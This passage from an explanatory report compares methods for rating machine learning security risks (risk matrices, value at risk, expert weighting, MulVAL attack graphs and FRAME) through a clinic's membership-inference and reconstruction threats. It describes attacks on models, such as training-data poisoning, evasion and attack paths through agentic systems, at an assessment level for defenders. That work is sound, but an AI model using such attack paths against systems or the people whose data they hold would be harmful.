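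The ratings after controls are less robust. Nassi and colleagues estimated that, with a set of defences in place, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced expertise, inside knowledge and months of preparation. This lowers the average score to 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2, and no risk is higher than medium. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, and six of the threats would be high again. They also gave every class of threat the same new scores, although they list only one applicable defence for one class and five for others. Google told them it had deployed and internally tested several layers of defence, but the new scores are based on judgement rather than those tests.

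### Five attacks with the top value

A matrix can also give the same value to threats that call for different responses. Ud din and Ahmed simulated seven kinds of false or missing sensor data in a car's lane-keeping system. Five received the maximum risk value of 5 because each had a severe impact and high feasibility. Three of these five had an attack-potential total of 1 and the other two had a total of 8, all well within the "high" band.

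At least one of the car's monitoring systems flagged between 66% and 100% of the data from four of these attacks, but none flagged more than 2.4% of the data from the fifth, a new attack designed to avoid detection. A manufacturer who saw only the five equal values would have no reason to work on the new attack first.

To separate them, ud din and Ahmed add a factor, E, to the standard's formula, making it R = 1 + I × F × E, where E is the share of the attack's data that the best monitor misses. The new attack now scores 4.91, and the other four score between 1.00 and 2.35. This ranking is more useful, but E may understate the value of monitoring. A monitor that flags 66% of the data would probably detect the attack almost at once, yet E only reduces I × F to about a third of its original value.

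This adjustment suits a car better than the clinic. An alarm may let a car switch to a safe mode before it leaves its lane, but if the clinic finds a suspicious query in its log an hour later, the employee already knows the answer. The clinic should lower its risk rating to account for detection only if it can block the query before the assistant answers.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that matrices can not only tie unequal risks but also rank them in the wrong order. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his argument with a matrix of four cells. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the true risk is their product. A threat's rating is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

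Suppose the line between low and high is at 0.5. Two threats with a likelihood and severity of 0.6 and of 0.9 both get a high rating, although their true risks are 0.36 and 0.81. Here are two threats that the matrix puts in the wrong order:

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | True risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Threat Y gets a higher rating than the other threat but has less than half the risk. In both rows, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Among all threats with that sum, those rated low have a true risk of at least 0.125, and those rated medium have a lower one. The matrix would therefore rank every pair of low and medium threats in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly.

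The example depends on severe harms being less likely than mild ones. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this to be common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms. The clinic may well face more curious employees than thieves who succeed in stealing the whole table.

Cox also worked out that, at a minimum, every threat with the top rating in a sound matrix should have a higher true risk than every threat with the bottom rating (Eight to Late, *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, 2009). The top rating therefore can't appear in the column for the lowest likelihood or the row for the lowest severity, because the true risk there can be close to zero.

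The EDPS matrix breaks this rule by giving its top rating to some unlikely harms, which is an error only if risk means likelihood multiplied by severity. The car standard's example matrix follows the rule, since it doesn't give its top value to the least feasible or least severe threats. But because it uses feasibility instead of likelihood, it may still not rank threats by expected harm.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. More severe infections were indeed much rarer (the correlation was −0.81). The matrix put none of these infections in the wrong order, and errors appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical infections based on the pattern in the data. However, the matrix's "low" category covered calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. They concluded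 that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

### When a coarse level is enough

Assessors often only need to decide what to examine next. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that uses language models to find attack paths in vehicle designs and give each threat scenario a risk level from 1 to 5. It produced more than 8,200 diagrams of possible attacks, far too many to study with careful probability estimates. In four car projects, it found 11 attack paths that testers confirmed and manufacturers or suppliers then fixed. These results show that an assessment can direct testers to real weaknesses, but not that a level 4 threat is always worse than a level 3 threat.

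For this kind of sorting, a tie does little harm if the organisation examines every threat in the top group. Cox's ordering errors matter more, because the organisation may never look further into a serious threat with a low rating. The clinic could guard against this by also checking a few lower-rated threats, especially frequent ones with moderate harm.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance allows one matrix to cover harm to people, finances and reputation if the organisation can express them in common terms, such as money. That condition is hard to meet in a DPIA. If an assessor can't say how much lost revenue equals one disclosed diagnosis, the two should go in separate matrices.

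### Simulating losses in money

In *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, Enríquez (2025) calls matrices ineffective and proposes estimating losses in dollars. Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the loss an organisation is not expected to exceed in a given period, at a stated level of confidence. A 95% value at risk of $80,000 for a year means a 5% chance of losing more than that.

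In Enríquez's invented example, criminals tamper with the data behind a system that ranks people, so that it favours men. The assessor enters a minimum, most likely and maximum value for each quantity:

| Quantity | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attacker's capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strength of the defences | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity per successful attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
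| Chance of fines or court awards | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of fines or court awards | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

A computer then simulates 1,000 possible years, drawing a value from each range for every year. An attack causes a loss when the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. Losses average $55,884 a year, but fall below $30,743 in a tenth of the simulated years and exceed $87,879 in another tenth.

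A rough calculation shows where the average comes from. Giving the most likely value four times the weight of the minimum or maximum yields about 5.2 attempts a year. Nearly all succeed, because the attacker is usually much stronger than the defences. Each successful attempt costs about $4,200 in lost productivity and an average of $6,700 in fines or court awards, for a total of about $56,000 a year.

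Unlike a risk matrix, the simulation keeps the frequency of attempts separate from the size of the loss and shows how uncertain the result is. An organisation can also rerun it with stronger defences and compare the saving with their cost. But the results are only as accurate as the ranges used as inputs, and simulating 1,000 years adds no evidence about how often criminals will attack.

Enríquez's final figure also leaves out the worst years. He removes the lowest and highest tenths of the results, then takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which is $81,589. That is about the 86th percentile of the full set, so around one year in seven would be worse. An organisation that wants to prepare for a bad year should use the full set.

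The model uses fines to represent harm to people's rights. Enríquez argues that this harm is hard to measure directly, and that data protection authorities have to estimate it when they set a penalty. He therefore suggests predicting how the authorities will behave. These predictions may help a company budget for penalties, but they leave out harm that an authority never discovers or doesn't punish.

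Threat A could easily stay undiscovered. Suppose the clinic's regulator learns of one in a hundred such lookups and imposes a $50,000 fine each time. The expected fine is $500 per lookup, even if the patient loses a job or a relationship. If the clinic deleted its logs, discovery would be less likely and the calculated risk would fall, but the risk to the patient would stay the same. The clinic could use the simulation to plan its own security spending, but it would still need to assess the harm to patients separately in its DPIA.

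## Expert weights and attack graphs for production systems

The clinic's model is one part of a larger system. Software extracts patient records from storage, prepares them, trains the model, saves the model file and answers partners' queries, and a weakness in any of these parts can give an attacker a way into the others. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to assess such a system as a whole. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the Japanese company NEC, point out that existing security tools treat a training file like any other file, even though someone who can change it can also change the model's decisions.

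They list 15 kinds of assets, including the store of raw data, the store of values prepared for training, and the model file. They also distinguish 11 kinds of attacker access, such as reading the training data or holding the model file. Seeing a model's confidence scores and seeing only its decisions are separate kinds, so an attacker's access could be classified differently if the clinic stopped returning scores. They list attackers' knowledge separately, because an employee may know which algorithm the clinic used without being able to open the model file.

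### Turning comparisons into weights

Bitton and colleagues give each attack a severity score modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The score is a weighted average of attributes in four groups: the access and knowledge an attack requires (the "attacker model"), its impact, its complexity and its performance (how well it works).

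The weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare attributes two at a time and state which matters more, and by how much. Suppose the clinic's security adviser decides that impact matters 3 times as much as access and 5 times as much as performance, and that access matters twice as much as performance:

| | Impact | Access | Performance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
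| Impact | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Access | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Performance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

One way to get the weights is to multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46. Dividing each result by their total, 3.80, makes the weights add up to 1.

The adviser's answers don't quite fit together. If impact matters 3 times as much as access, and access twice as much as performance, impact should matter 6 times as much as performance, not 5. The consistency ratio compares such mismatches with those in random answers:

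consistency ratio = (λ − *n*) / ((*n* − 1) × *RI*)

*n* is the number of attributes, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the comparison table, which equals *n* when the answers are perfectly consistent. *RI* is the average of (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) for random answers, about 0.58 for three attributes. The adviser's λ is 3.004, so the ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If the adviser had said that performance matters twice as much as impact, the ratio would have been 0.63.

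The hierarchy keeps the number of questions manageable. Comparing every pair of 20 attributes takes 190 questions, but if the attributes are sorted into four groups of five, comparing the attributes within each group and the groups with each other takes 46.

Eight experts in machine learning attacks and cybersecurity completed the questionnaire. Any expert whose consistency ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers until it fell below that limit. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong. The experts gave the most weight to the attacker model and less to impact and performance. They considered access to the deployed model file the hardest to obtain.

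Difficult access lowers an attack's score, so this "severity" is largely a measure of feasibility. Black-box membership inference scores 7.7, higher than the 7.0 for data theft through a breach, even though a thief gets whole records. Both attacks count as "information disclosure", regardless of what data they disclose or how many people it concerns. The 7.7 may also be too high, because the scoring table lists only query access and some knowledge of the model's task as requirements, while according to the text the attacker also needs some of the training data or partial knowledge of it.

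The clinic can test how much the weights matter by turning its invented estimates into scores out of 10. The last column swaps the weights of impact and access:

| Threat | Impact | Ease of access | Performance | Score, impact weighted most | Score, access weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: membership inference | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| B: reconstruction | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| C: theft of the table | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

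Membership inference moves from last place to first. The two sets of weights are equally consistent, so the clinic can't use the consistency check to choose between them.

A single decisive obstacle barely changes the score, as with the average for AI assistants. If nobody could obtain the model file, reconstruction's score when impact is weighted most would fall only from 6.0 to 5.6, still above membership inference. FRAME, a later framework from the same university, avoids this problem by multiplying its factors.

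Experts can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert ranking of security risks in language model applications with a ranking based on 6,639 recorded incidents. About 29 practitioners had scored the risks for OWASP, a community of security specialists. Agreement between the two rankings was about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the 90% interval included 0.

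The error may lie in the incident data as much as in the experts' judgments. Lambros and Wilson, who both lead the OWASP project, used language models to sort the incidents, and the share of correct labels ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. The 2026 list gives the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The clinic could also treat expert weights as provisional and check whether reasonable changes to them alter its ranking.

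### How facts and rules produce an attack path

In the second part of their method, Bitton and colleagues use an attack graph, a diagram of the paths an attack could take through a system. They extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds these graphs from facts about a system and rules about attacks. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the tool adds the rule's consequence as a new fact, which may then satisfy a condition of another rule.

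The extension adds facts specific to machine learning, such as which data trained which model. Under one of its rules, a malicious person has "model access" if they can read the file that stores the model.

The clinic could enter four facts:

- The storage server accepts logins from the internet.
- One account on the server has a weak password.
- That account can read the training table and the model file.
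- The model is vulnerable to reconstruction.

From these, suitable rules would produce the following steps:

1. An outsider reaches the server, guesses the password and logs in.
2. The outsider can now read everything the account can read.
3. Copying the training table completes Threat C.
4. Copying the model file gives the outsider white-box access, and because the model is vulnerable, they can reconstruct patient records, which completes Threat B.

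The graph shows that one weak password leads to both theft and reconstruction, which a list of threats would present as separate problems. It also records the facts and rules behind each step. According to *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), this lets an analyst see exactly which facts and rules lead to a compromise. If the clinic disagrees with the result, it can look for an incorrect fact or rule instead of arguing about an overall score.

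### Putting numbers on the path

Bitton and colleagues assign a probability to each weakness. An ordinary software flaw gets 0.71 if it is easy to exploit, 0.61 if it is moderately hard and 0.35 if it is hard. In their worked example, an attack on the model itself gets 0.61 for medium performance and 0.35 for low performance. A path's likelihood is the product of the probabilities along it, and its risk is that likelihood multiplied by the impact. If an attacker can reach the same point by two routes with probabilities *a* and *b*, the combined probability is *a* + *b* − *ab*.

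Suppose the clinic's password is easy to guess (0.71), reconstruction performs poorly (0.35), and disclosure has an impact of 0.33. The risk is 0.71 × 0.33 = 0.23 for theft and 0.71 × 0.35 × 0.33 = 0.08 for reconstruction. A strong password would block this path to both attacks.

If a supplier also keeps a copy of the model file on a laptop that is moderately hard to break into (0.61), an attacker has two routes to the file. Their combined probability is 0.89, which raises the risk of reconstruction to 0.10. Fixing the password would then remove the theft path but lower the risk only to 0.07.

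Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simplified system that they designed to be vulnerable. They looked only at "evasion", in which an attacker makes the model give a wrong answer, so the example doesn't cover leaks of personal data. The graph contained two paths:

| Path | Steps | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries | Reach the prediction service, query the model, craft an input that fools it | 0.61 × 0.33 | 0.2 |
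| Poisoned training data | Reach the web server, take it over, reach the data store, alter the training data, exploit the retrained model | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 | 0.1 |

Direct queries rank first, although poisoning has twice the impact, because poisoning depends on three weaknesses instead of one.

This ranking is weakly supported because the three probabilities are constants that CVSS uses to score complexity, not measured success rates. Membership inference that exposed only 5% of the clinic's patients would still be assigned a probability of at least 0.35. The printed formula for attacks on models also contradicts the worked example, because it gives 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low. An assessor who followed the formula would calculate a risk of 0.20 for both paths.

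Another problem is that tampering and denial of service (making a system unusable) have the same impact value, 0.33, although the experts had given tampering nearly three times the weight.

The formula for combining routes assumes they are independent. If the clinic kept a backup of the model file under the same weak password, the formula would raise the chance of access from 0.71 to 0.92, even though anyone who failed to guess the password would get neither copy. The clinic can rely on the graph to find shared weaknesses, but it should replace the built-in probabilities with its own test results where it has them.

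An attack graph also needs regular maintenance, because the tool can't find an attack that nobody has described in its rules. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), also at Ben-Gurion University, extended MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents work together. They found no standard database of weaknesses in language models, so they started one. They then modelled multi-step attacks on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes how to use AI to draft MulVAL rules from ordinary language, but leaves measuring the rules' accuracy to future work. Until someone measures it, a security specialist should check each drafted rule, since a missing condition could create a false path and an unnecessary condition could hide a real one.

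### Scoring controls and measuring effort

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, had taken a different approach a year before Bitton and colleagues. They score an organisation's controls instead of ranking its threats. The assessor uses:

- a fixed weight from 0 to 5 for how much each control helps confidentiality, integrity or availability
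- a score from 0 to 5 for how relevant the control is to each asset
- a value from 1 to 100 for each asset
- a score from 0 to 1 for how well the organisation has implemented the control

Breier and colleagues left out pairwise comparisons because they would require too many inputs. Their only test is an invented example with three controls and four assets. For the first asset's confidentiality, one control has a weight of 2 and a relevance of 2, and another has a weight of 4 and a relevance of 5. Multiplying weight by relevance gives 4 and 20, so the controls account for 17% and 83% of the protection score. If the organisation fully implements the first and half implements the second, the score is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.58 out of 1.

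Because these shares always add up to 100%, a control can look much better than it is. The most valuable asset in the example has only one control that helps prevent leaks, with a weight of 2 and a relevance of 1. That control accounts for 100% of the score, so implementing it fully gives a perfect score. The clinic could use the method to find badly implemented controls, but a high score would not show that it has enough controls.

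In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to measure an attack directly. They trained a model to recognise German road signs, then poisoned half of its training images so that it would misread signs. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They measured the attacker's effort as 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, 9% of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Schröder and Breier couldn't combine these figures into one number because steps, seconds and memory have no common unit, and they had no comparable measurements from other attacks. The car security standard avoids this problem by converting time and equipment into points, but the conversion rates are a convention. Schröder and Breier's separate figures are more transparent, although they don't include the effort of getting access to half the training images, which may be the hardest part.

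The four measures of damage have a reported total of 4.62, but each can contribute at most 1, so the total can't exceed 4. The published values add up to 3.89. An assessor reusing the method should recalculate the damage from the underlying measurements.

### How often organisations meet these attacks

None of these methods estimates whether anyone will try an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone get around the protections of an AI system. Twenty-four (17.3%) had, and their descriptions fell into four groups:

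| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on the machine learning itself | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No usable details | 9 |

Three of the five attacks on machine learning were evasion and two were poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, which involved self-driving vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Nobody described membership inference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the attack can consist of a few ordinary-looking queries. The researchers recruited many respondents through personal contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole.

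Only 17.2% of the practitioners thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was likely or very likely. Those who dismissed membership inference mostly said that it didn't apply to their use (10 replies) or that their data weren't sensitive (9). Neither reason applies to the clinic, yet the 18 respondents who worked in healthcare were no more worried about membership inference than the others.

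Public collections of incidents are small. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) gathered 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from ignoring ordinary security and privacy practices. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counts 26 attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, returned another 254 entries. However, a report that mentions an "attack" doesn't necessarily describe an attack on a model.

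Newer surveys suggest that attacks on AI systems are becoming more common. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) found that 97% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) found that more than 20% of organisations had a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services (27% each). Attack graphs are well suited to tracing these weaknesses in the systems around the model.

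The clinic can't use 20% as its own chance of an attack, because all 602 organisations in the 2026 study had already suffered a data breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* also gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches through "model inversion", so some organisations apparently believe they have experienced one. But the term is ambiguous, and an average cost doesn't measure how often these breaches happen.

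For ordinary attacks, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack of some kind in the previous 12 months. The figure excludes unnoticed attacks, but it covers far more than attempts to steal one table. The clinic's assumption that 40% of similar clinics face an attempted theft of their training table each year is therefore probably too high.

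The clinic has even less evidence for its assumption that 50% face an attempt at membership inference. At 50%, Threat A has a risk score of 160, compared with 48 for Threat B, reconstruction. If only 5% face an attempt, the score drops to 16 and Threat A ranks last. The two threats tie at 15%, so the clinic only needs a reason to believe that the true figure is above or below 15% to rank them. It could start by searching its query logs for cases where a partner clinic looked up a patient who had no appointment there.

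## FRAME, a score that multiplies feasibility, success rate and impact

Bitton and colleagues gave each attack on a model a fixed probability, regardless of how often it had succeeded in experiments. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) replaced these probabilities with success rates from published papers. It scores each attack from 0 to 10 by multiplying its feasibility, success rate and impact, so the score is zero if any of the three is zero.

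Shapira and colleagues call FRAME the first comprehensive framework for assessing attacks on machine learning across different kinds of systems. That claim is somewhat overstated, because the earlier method that Shabtai, a co-author of FRAME, wrote with Bitton isn't tied to one kind of system either. The FRAME paper doesn't cite it. FRAME's main advances are the published success rates and the automation, since software does the rest once someone has filled in a questionnaire.

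### A questionnaire about one attacker

The assessor starts by choosing a single attacker, such as a customer, an employee or an outsider. Someone who works with the system then answers 33 questions, which require no knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Eleven are about how severe various consequences would be, 18 are about conditions that help or hinder the chosen attacker, and four are about the model's type, task, data and field. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. For a model that scores product reviews, a question about "specific data samples" becomes one about a specific review.

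Answers such as "very high" or "hard" become numbers from 0 to 1, but Shapira and colleagues don't publish the conversion.

A map prepared in advance links each of 78 attacks to the feasibility factors it depends on and the impacts it would have. Thirteen are privacy attacks: three versions each of membership inference, reconstruction and property inference (learning general characteristics of the training data), and four of model extraction, which copies the model. The map doesn't include ordinary theft, so the clinic gets no score for Threat C, theft of the training table, which ranked first in the clinic's calculation with percentages.

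In the map, membership inference and reconstruction depend on the same factors if both use the model's confidence scores. They therefore get the same feasibility score, and their overall scores can differ only because of success rate and impact.

### From answers to a score

FRAME calculates the score for each attack in nine steps:

| Step | Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General feasibility | *F* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … | Each *f* is the score of one factor the attack depends on |
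| 2 | Digital feasibility | *F* × *d* | *d* is how easily the attacker can send the model digital inputs |
| 3 | Physical feasibility | *F* × *p* | *p* is how easily the attacker can change what the model's sensors pick up |
| 4 | Scaled feasibility | *N* = (log(feasibility + ε) − min) / (max − min) | ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero; min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks |
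| 5 | Impact | *I* = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … | Each *s* is the severity of one consequence |
| 6 | Success rate | *R* = (*w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) | Each *B* is the average rate in one group of published results, and *w* is that group's weight |
| 7 | Likelihood by one route | *N* × *R* | Calculated separately for digital and physical attacks |
| 8 | Overall likelihood | *L* = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood) | The chance that at least one route works |
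| 9 | Final score | *S* = 10 × *L* × *I*, with a maximum of 10 | The attacks are ranked by this score |

In step 6, the software looks for published attacks that match both the attack being assessed and the system. If it finds exact matches, it uses only those. Otherwise it loosens the criteria one stage at a time and gives less weight to each looser group. Suppose Threat A, membership inference by a partner's employee, has no exact matches. If the closest group has an average success rate of 25% and a weight of 3, and a looser group has a rate of 5% and a weight of 1, the estimate is (3 × 25% + 1 × 5%) / 4 = 20%. The actual weights are unpublished.

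### How the logarithm reverses the clinic's ranking

Suppose the clinic assumes the attacker is a partner's employee. For Threat A, the employee can query the model easily (0.9), see its confidence scores (0.8) and get some similar patient records (0.5). Threat B, reconstruction, requires the model file (0.1) and similar records (0.5). FRAME's map lists more factors for both attacks, but these are enough to show the effect.

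The clinic's model has no physical route, so only the digital one counts. This employee cannot carry out a third attack on the list, so its feasibility is zero. Epsilon (ε) is 0.001. All these inputs are invented.

| | A: membership inference | B: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the factors | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood without scaling | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Scaled feasibility | 1.00 | 0.67 |
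| Likelihood in FRAME | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Without scaling, Threat A is almost three times as likely as Threat B, but scaling makes B considerably more likely than A. This is because the logarithm shrinks the difference in feasibility but not the difference in success rate. A's feasibility product is about seven times B's before scaling, but its scaled feasibility is only 1.5 times as high. B's success rate remains 2.5 times A's.

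Shapira and colleagues use a logarithm to stop very high feasibility scores from dominating the result. They could have done this without changing the threats' ranking by multiplying all the factors first and then taking the logarithm of the product.

The order also depends on numbers unrelated to either threat. If epsilon were 0.1 instead of 0.001, B's likelihood would be 0.13 and A would lead. If epsilon were one in a million, B's likelihood would be 0.42. Shapira and colleagues don't publish the value they used. If the third attack's feasibility were 0.02 instead of zero, B's likelihood would fall to 0.16. Without the third attack, it would be zero, because the least feasible attack on the list always gets a scaled feasibility of zero. A's likelihood would be 0.20 in every case, because the most feasible attack always gets a scaled feasibility of 1.

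This becomes a problem when the clinic adds a control. If the control halves A's product to 0.18, A is still the most feasible attack, so its likelihood stays at 0.20. B's likelihood rises from 0.33 to 0.38, although Threat B has not changed. To measure the residual risk properly, the clinic would have to keep the original minimum and maximum when it recalculates.

For the same reason, scores from two questionnaires aren't on the same scale. If the clinic assessed a supplier as a second attacker, a 4 for the supplier and a 4 for the employee could mean different things. Shapira and colleagues suggest assessing each model in a larger system separately and merging the results into one ranked list, which would also mix scales.

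### Attacks that always score zero

The formulas can give a positive score to an impossible attack. For example, an attack that relies on confidence scores can't work on a model that returns only decisions, but the factor score is still above zero because decisions count as feedback. FRAME therefore adds two rules. An attack that needs confidence scores gets zero if the attacker can see neither the scores nor the model's inner workings. A white-box attack gets zero if the attacker has neither complete knowledge of the model nor full access to its inner workings.

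The first rule works well for Threat A. If the clinic stops returning confidence scores, the score for this version of membership inference drops to zero. Another version, which uses only the model's decisions, stays on the list, so the clinic can see that the employee has another way to attack.

The clinic entered 0.1 for Threat B because the employee probably can't get the model file but might. Under the second rule, anything short of complete knowledge or full access gives B a score of zero. If the clinic enters complete knowledge instead, the factor rises from 0.1 to 1 and B's likelihood rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The clinic could score the attack as if the employee had the file, then separately estimate how likely the employee is to get it.

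### An impact formula that runs backwards

Shapira and colleagues write that the impact score rises with the number and severity of the consequences, but under their printed formula it falls. If an attack has one consequence with a severity of 0.8, the formula gives an impact of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A consequence with the maximum severity of 1 gives an impact of zero, and therefore a risk score of zero.

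The version that fits their description subtracts the product from 1:

*I* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, does the same. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability by subtracting a product of this kind from 1.

In FRAME's map, membership inference has one consequence. Reconstruction has two, because the attacker learns both individual records and the general characteristics of the data. Suppose the clinic rates the severity of membership inference at 0.8, and the two consequences of reconstruction at 0.8 and 0.5:

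| | A: membership inference | B: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Impact, printed formula | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Impact, corrected formula | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Final score, printed formula | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Final score, corrected formula | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The error is probably in the paper, not the software. Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, and the same attack ranked first in five of them. It scored 7.48 for two systems and 5.984, exactly 80% of 7.48, for two others. The corrected formula would produce these scores if the attack had a likelihood of 0.748 for all four systems and a severity of 1 for the first two and 0.8 for the others. With equal likelihoods, the printed formula would give the higher score to the systems where the attack was less severe.

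Identical likelihoods across the four systems would be surprising, though, because FRAME is supposed to adapt feasibility and success rates to each one. The systems are an email filter, an image ranker and two models that score text on shopping sites. Nobody outside the project can check whether the likelihoods were identical, because the questionnaire answers are confidential.

### What multiplication assumes

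Multiplying the factors makes an attack with many requirements look less feasible. Three factors that each score 0.8 multiply to 0.51, and six multiply to 0.26. This makes sense if each factor is a separate obstacle. But if the map described one obstacle as two factors, the attack would look less feasible even though nothing about it had changed. CVSS also multiplies its factors for ease of attack, but it uses the same four for every flaw, so describing a flaw in more detail can't lower its score.

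Multiplication also treats the factors as unrelated. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, points out that a similar formula used to set counter-terrorism priorities doesn't adjust for correlations among its three terms. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that these correlations can reverse the formula's rankings.

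They can do the same to the clinic's unscaled likelihoods. Suppose the factor scores are the shares of employees who meet each condition. If everyone who can get the model file also has similar records, B's product should be 0.1 instead of 0.05. If A's three conditions overlap as little as possible, only 20% of employees meet all of them, instead of 36%. The likelihoods are then 0.05 for B and 0.04 for A, so B leads even without the logarithm. This case is extreme, and A stays ahead if the conditions for both attacks tend to occur together, which is more plausible.

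FRAME multiplies feasibility by a success rate and treats the result as a likelihood, but it isn't clear that the factor scores are probabilities. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) states that its own feasibility levels are not probabilities.

### Success rates from published papers

To build the dataset of success rates, Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers on attacks on machine learning, keeping those from 2010 onwards in selected journals and conferences. GPT-4o then extracted each attack, the experimental conditions and the success rate. A paper that tested two versions of an attack in two fields would produce four records. The software can repeat the search to update the success rates with new research.

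The researchers checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. They don't explain how they scored each record, so the average could mean that one record in five was useless, or that most records had a small mistake. In the first case, an estimate based on three records has about an even chance of including a useless one.

The dataset is also a poor match for privacy risks. Over 80% of the records concern integrity attacks, which make a model give wrong answers, and another 4% concern availability attacks, which slow a system down or make it unusable. That leaves less than 16% for privacy, or about eight records at most in a typical sample of 50, so the accuracy check barely tests privacy attacks. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers. The researchers searched for healthcare papers, but the questionnaire's six fields don't include healthcare, so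 the clinic would probably have to rely on looser matches from other fields.

Even an accurately copied success rate can mislead. The records have a field for the success rate but none for the false positive rate, and a membership inference result means little without it. Success rates for published attacks on language models can mislead too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used one AI model to judge the results of every simulated attack, and warns that a different judge could have produced completely different success rates. An average of rates from several papers may therefore combine numbers that measure different things.

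### Counting the old success rate twice

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adding a defence. Their example is adversarial retraining, which trains a model on attack inputs so that it learns to resist them. They multiply the original score by the attack's success rate against retrained models, which they take from published papers. An attack that scored 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after retraining gets 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8.

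But the original score already includes the original success rate. The new rate should replace the old one:

new score = old score × new success rate / old success rate

If the attack used to succeed 60% of the time, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 3.0. With FRAME's calculation, even a useless defence that left the success rate at 60% would lower the score from 6.0 to 3.6.

The error would be larger for the clinic because its success rates are lower. Suppose the clinic trains its model with added noise, which cuts the success rate of Threat A from 20% to 10%. The score should halve, from 1.6 to 0.8. FRAME's calculation gives 0.16, so a DPIA based on it would record only a fifth of the residual risk.

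### The test on six systems

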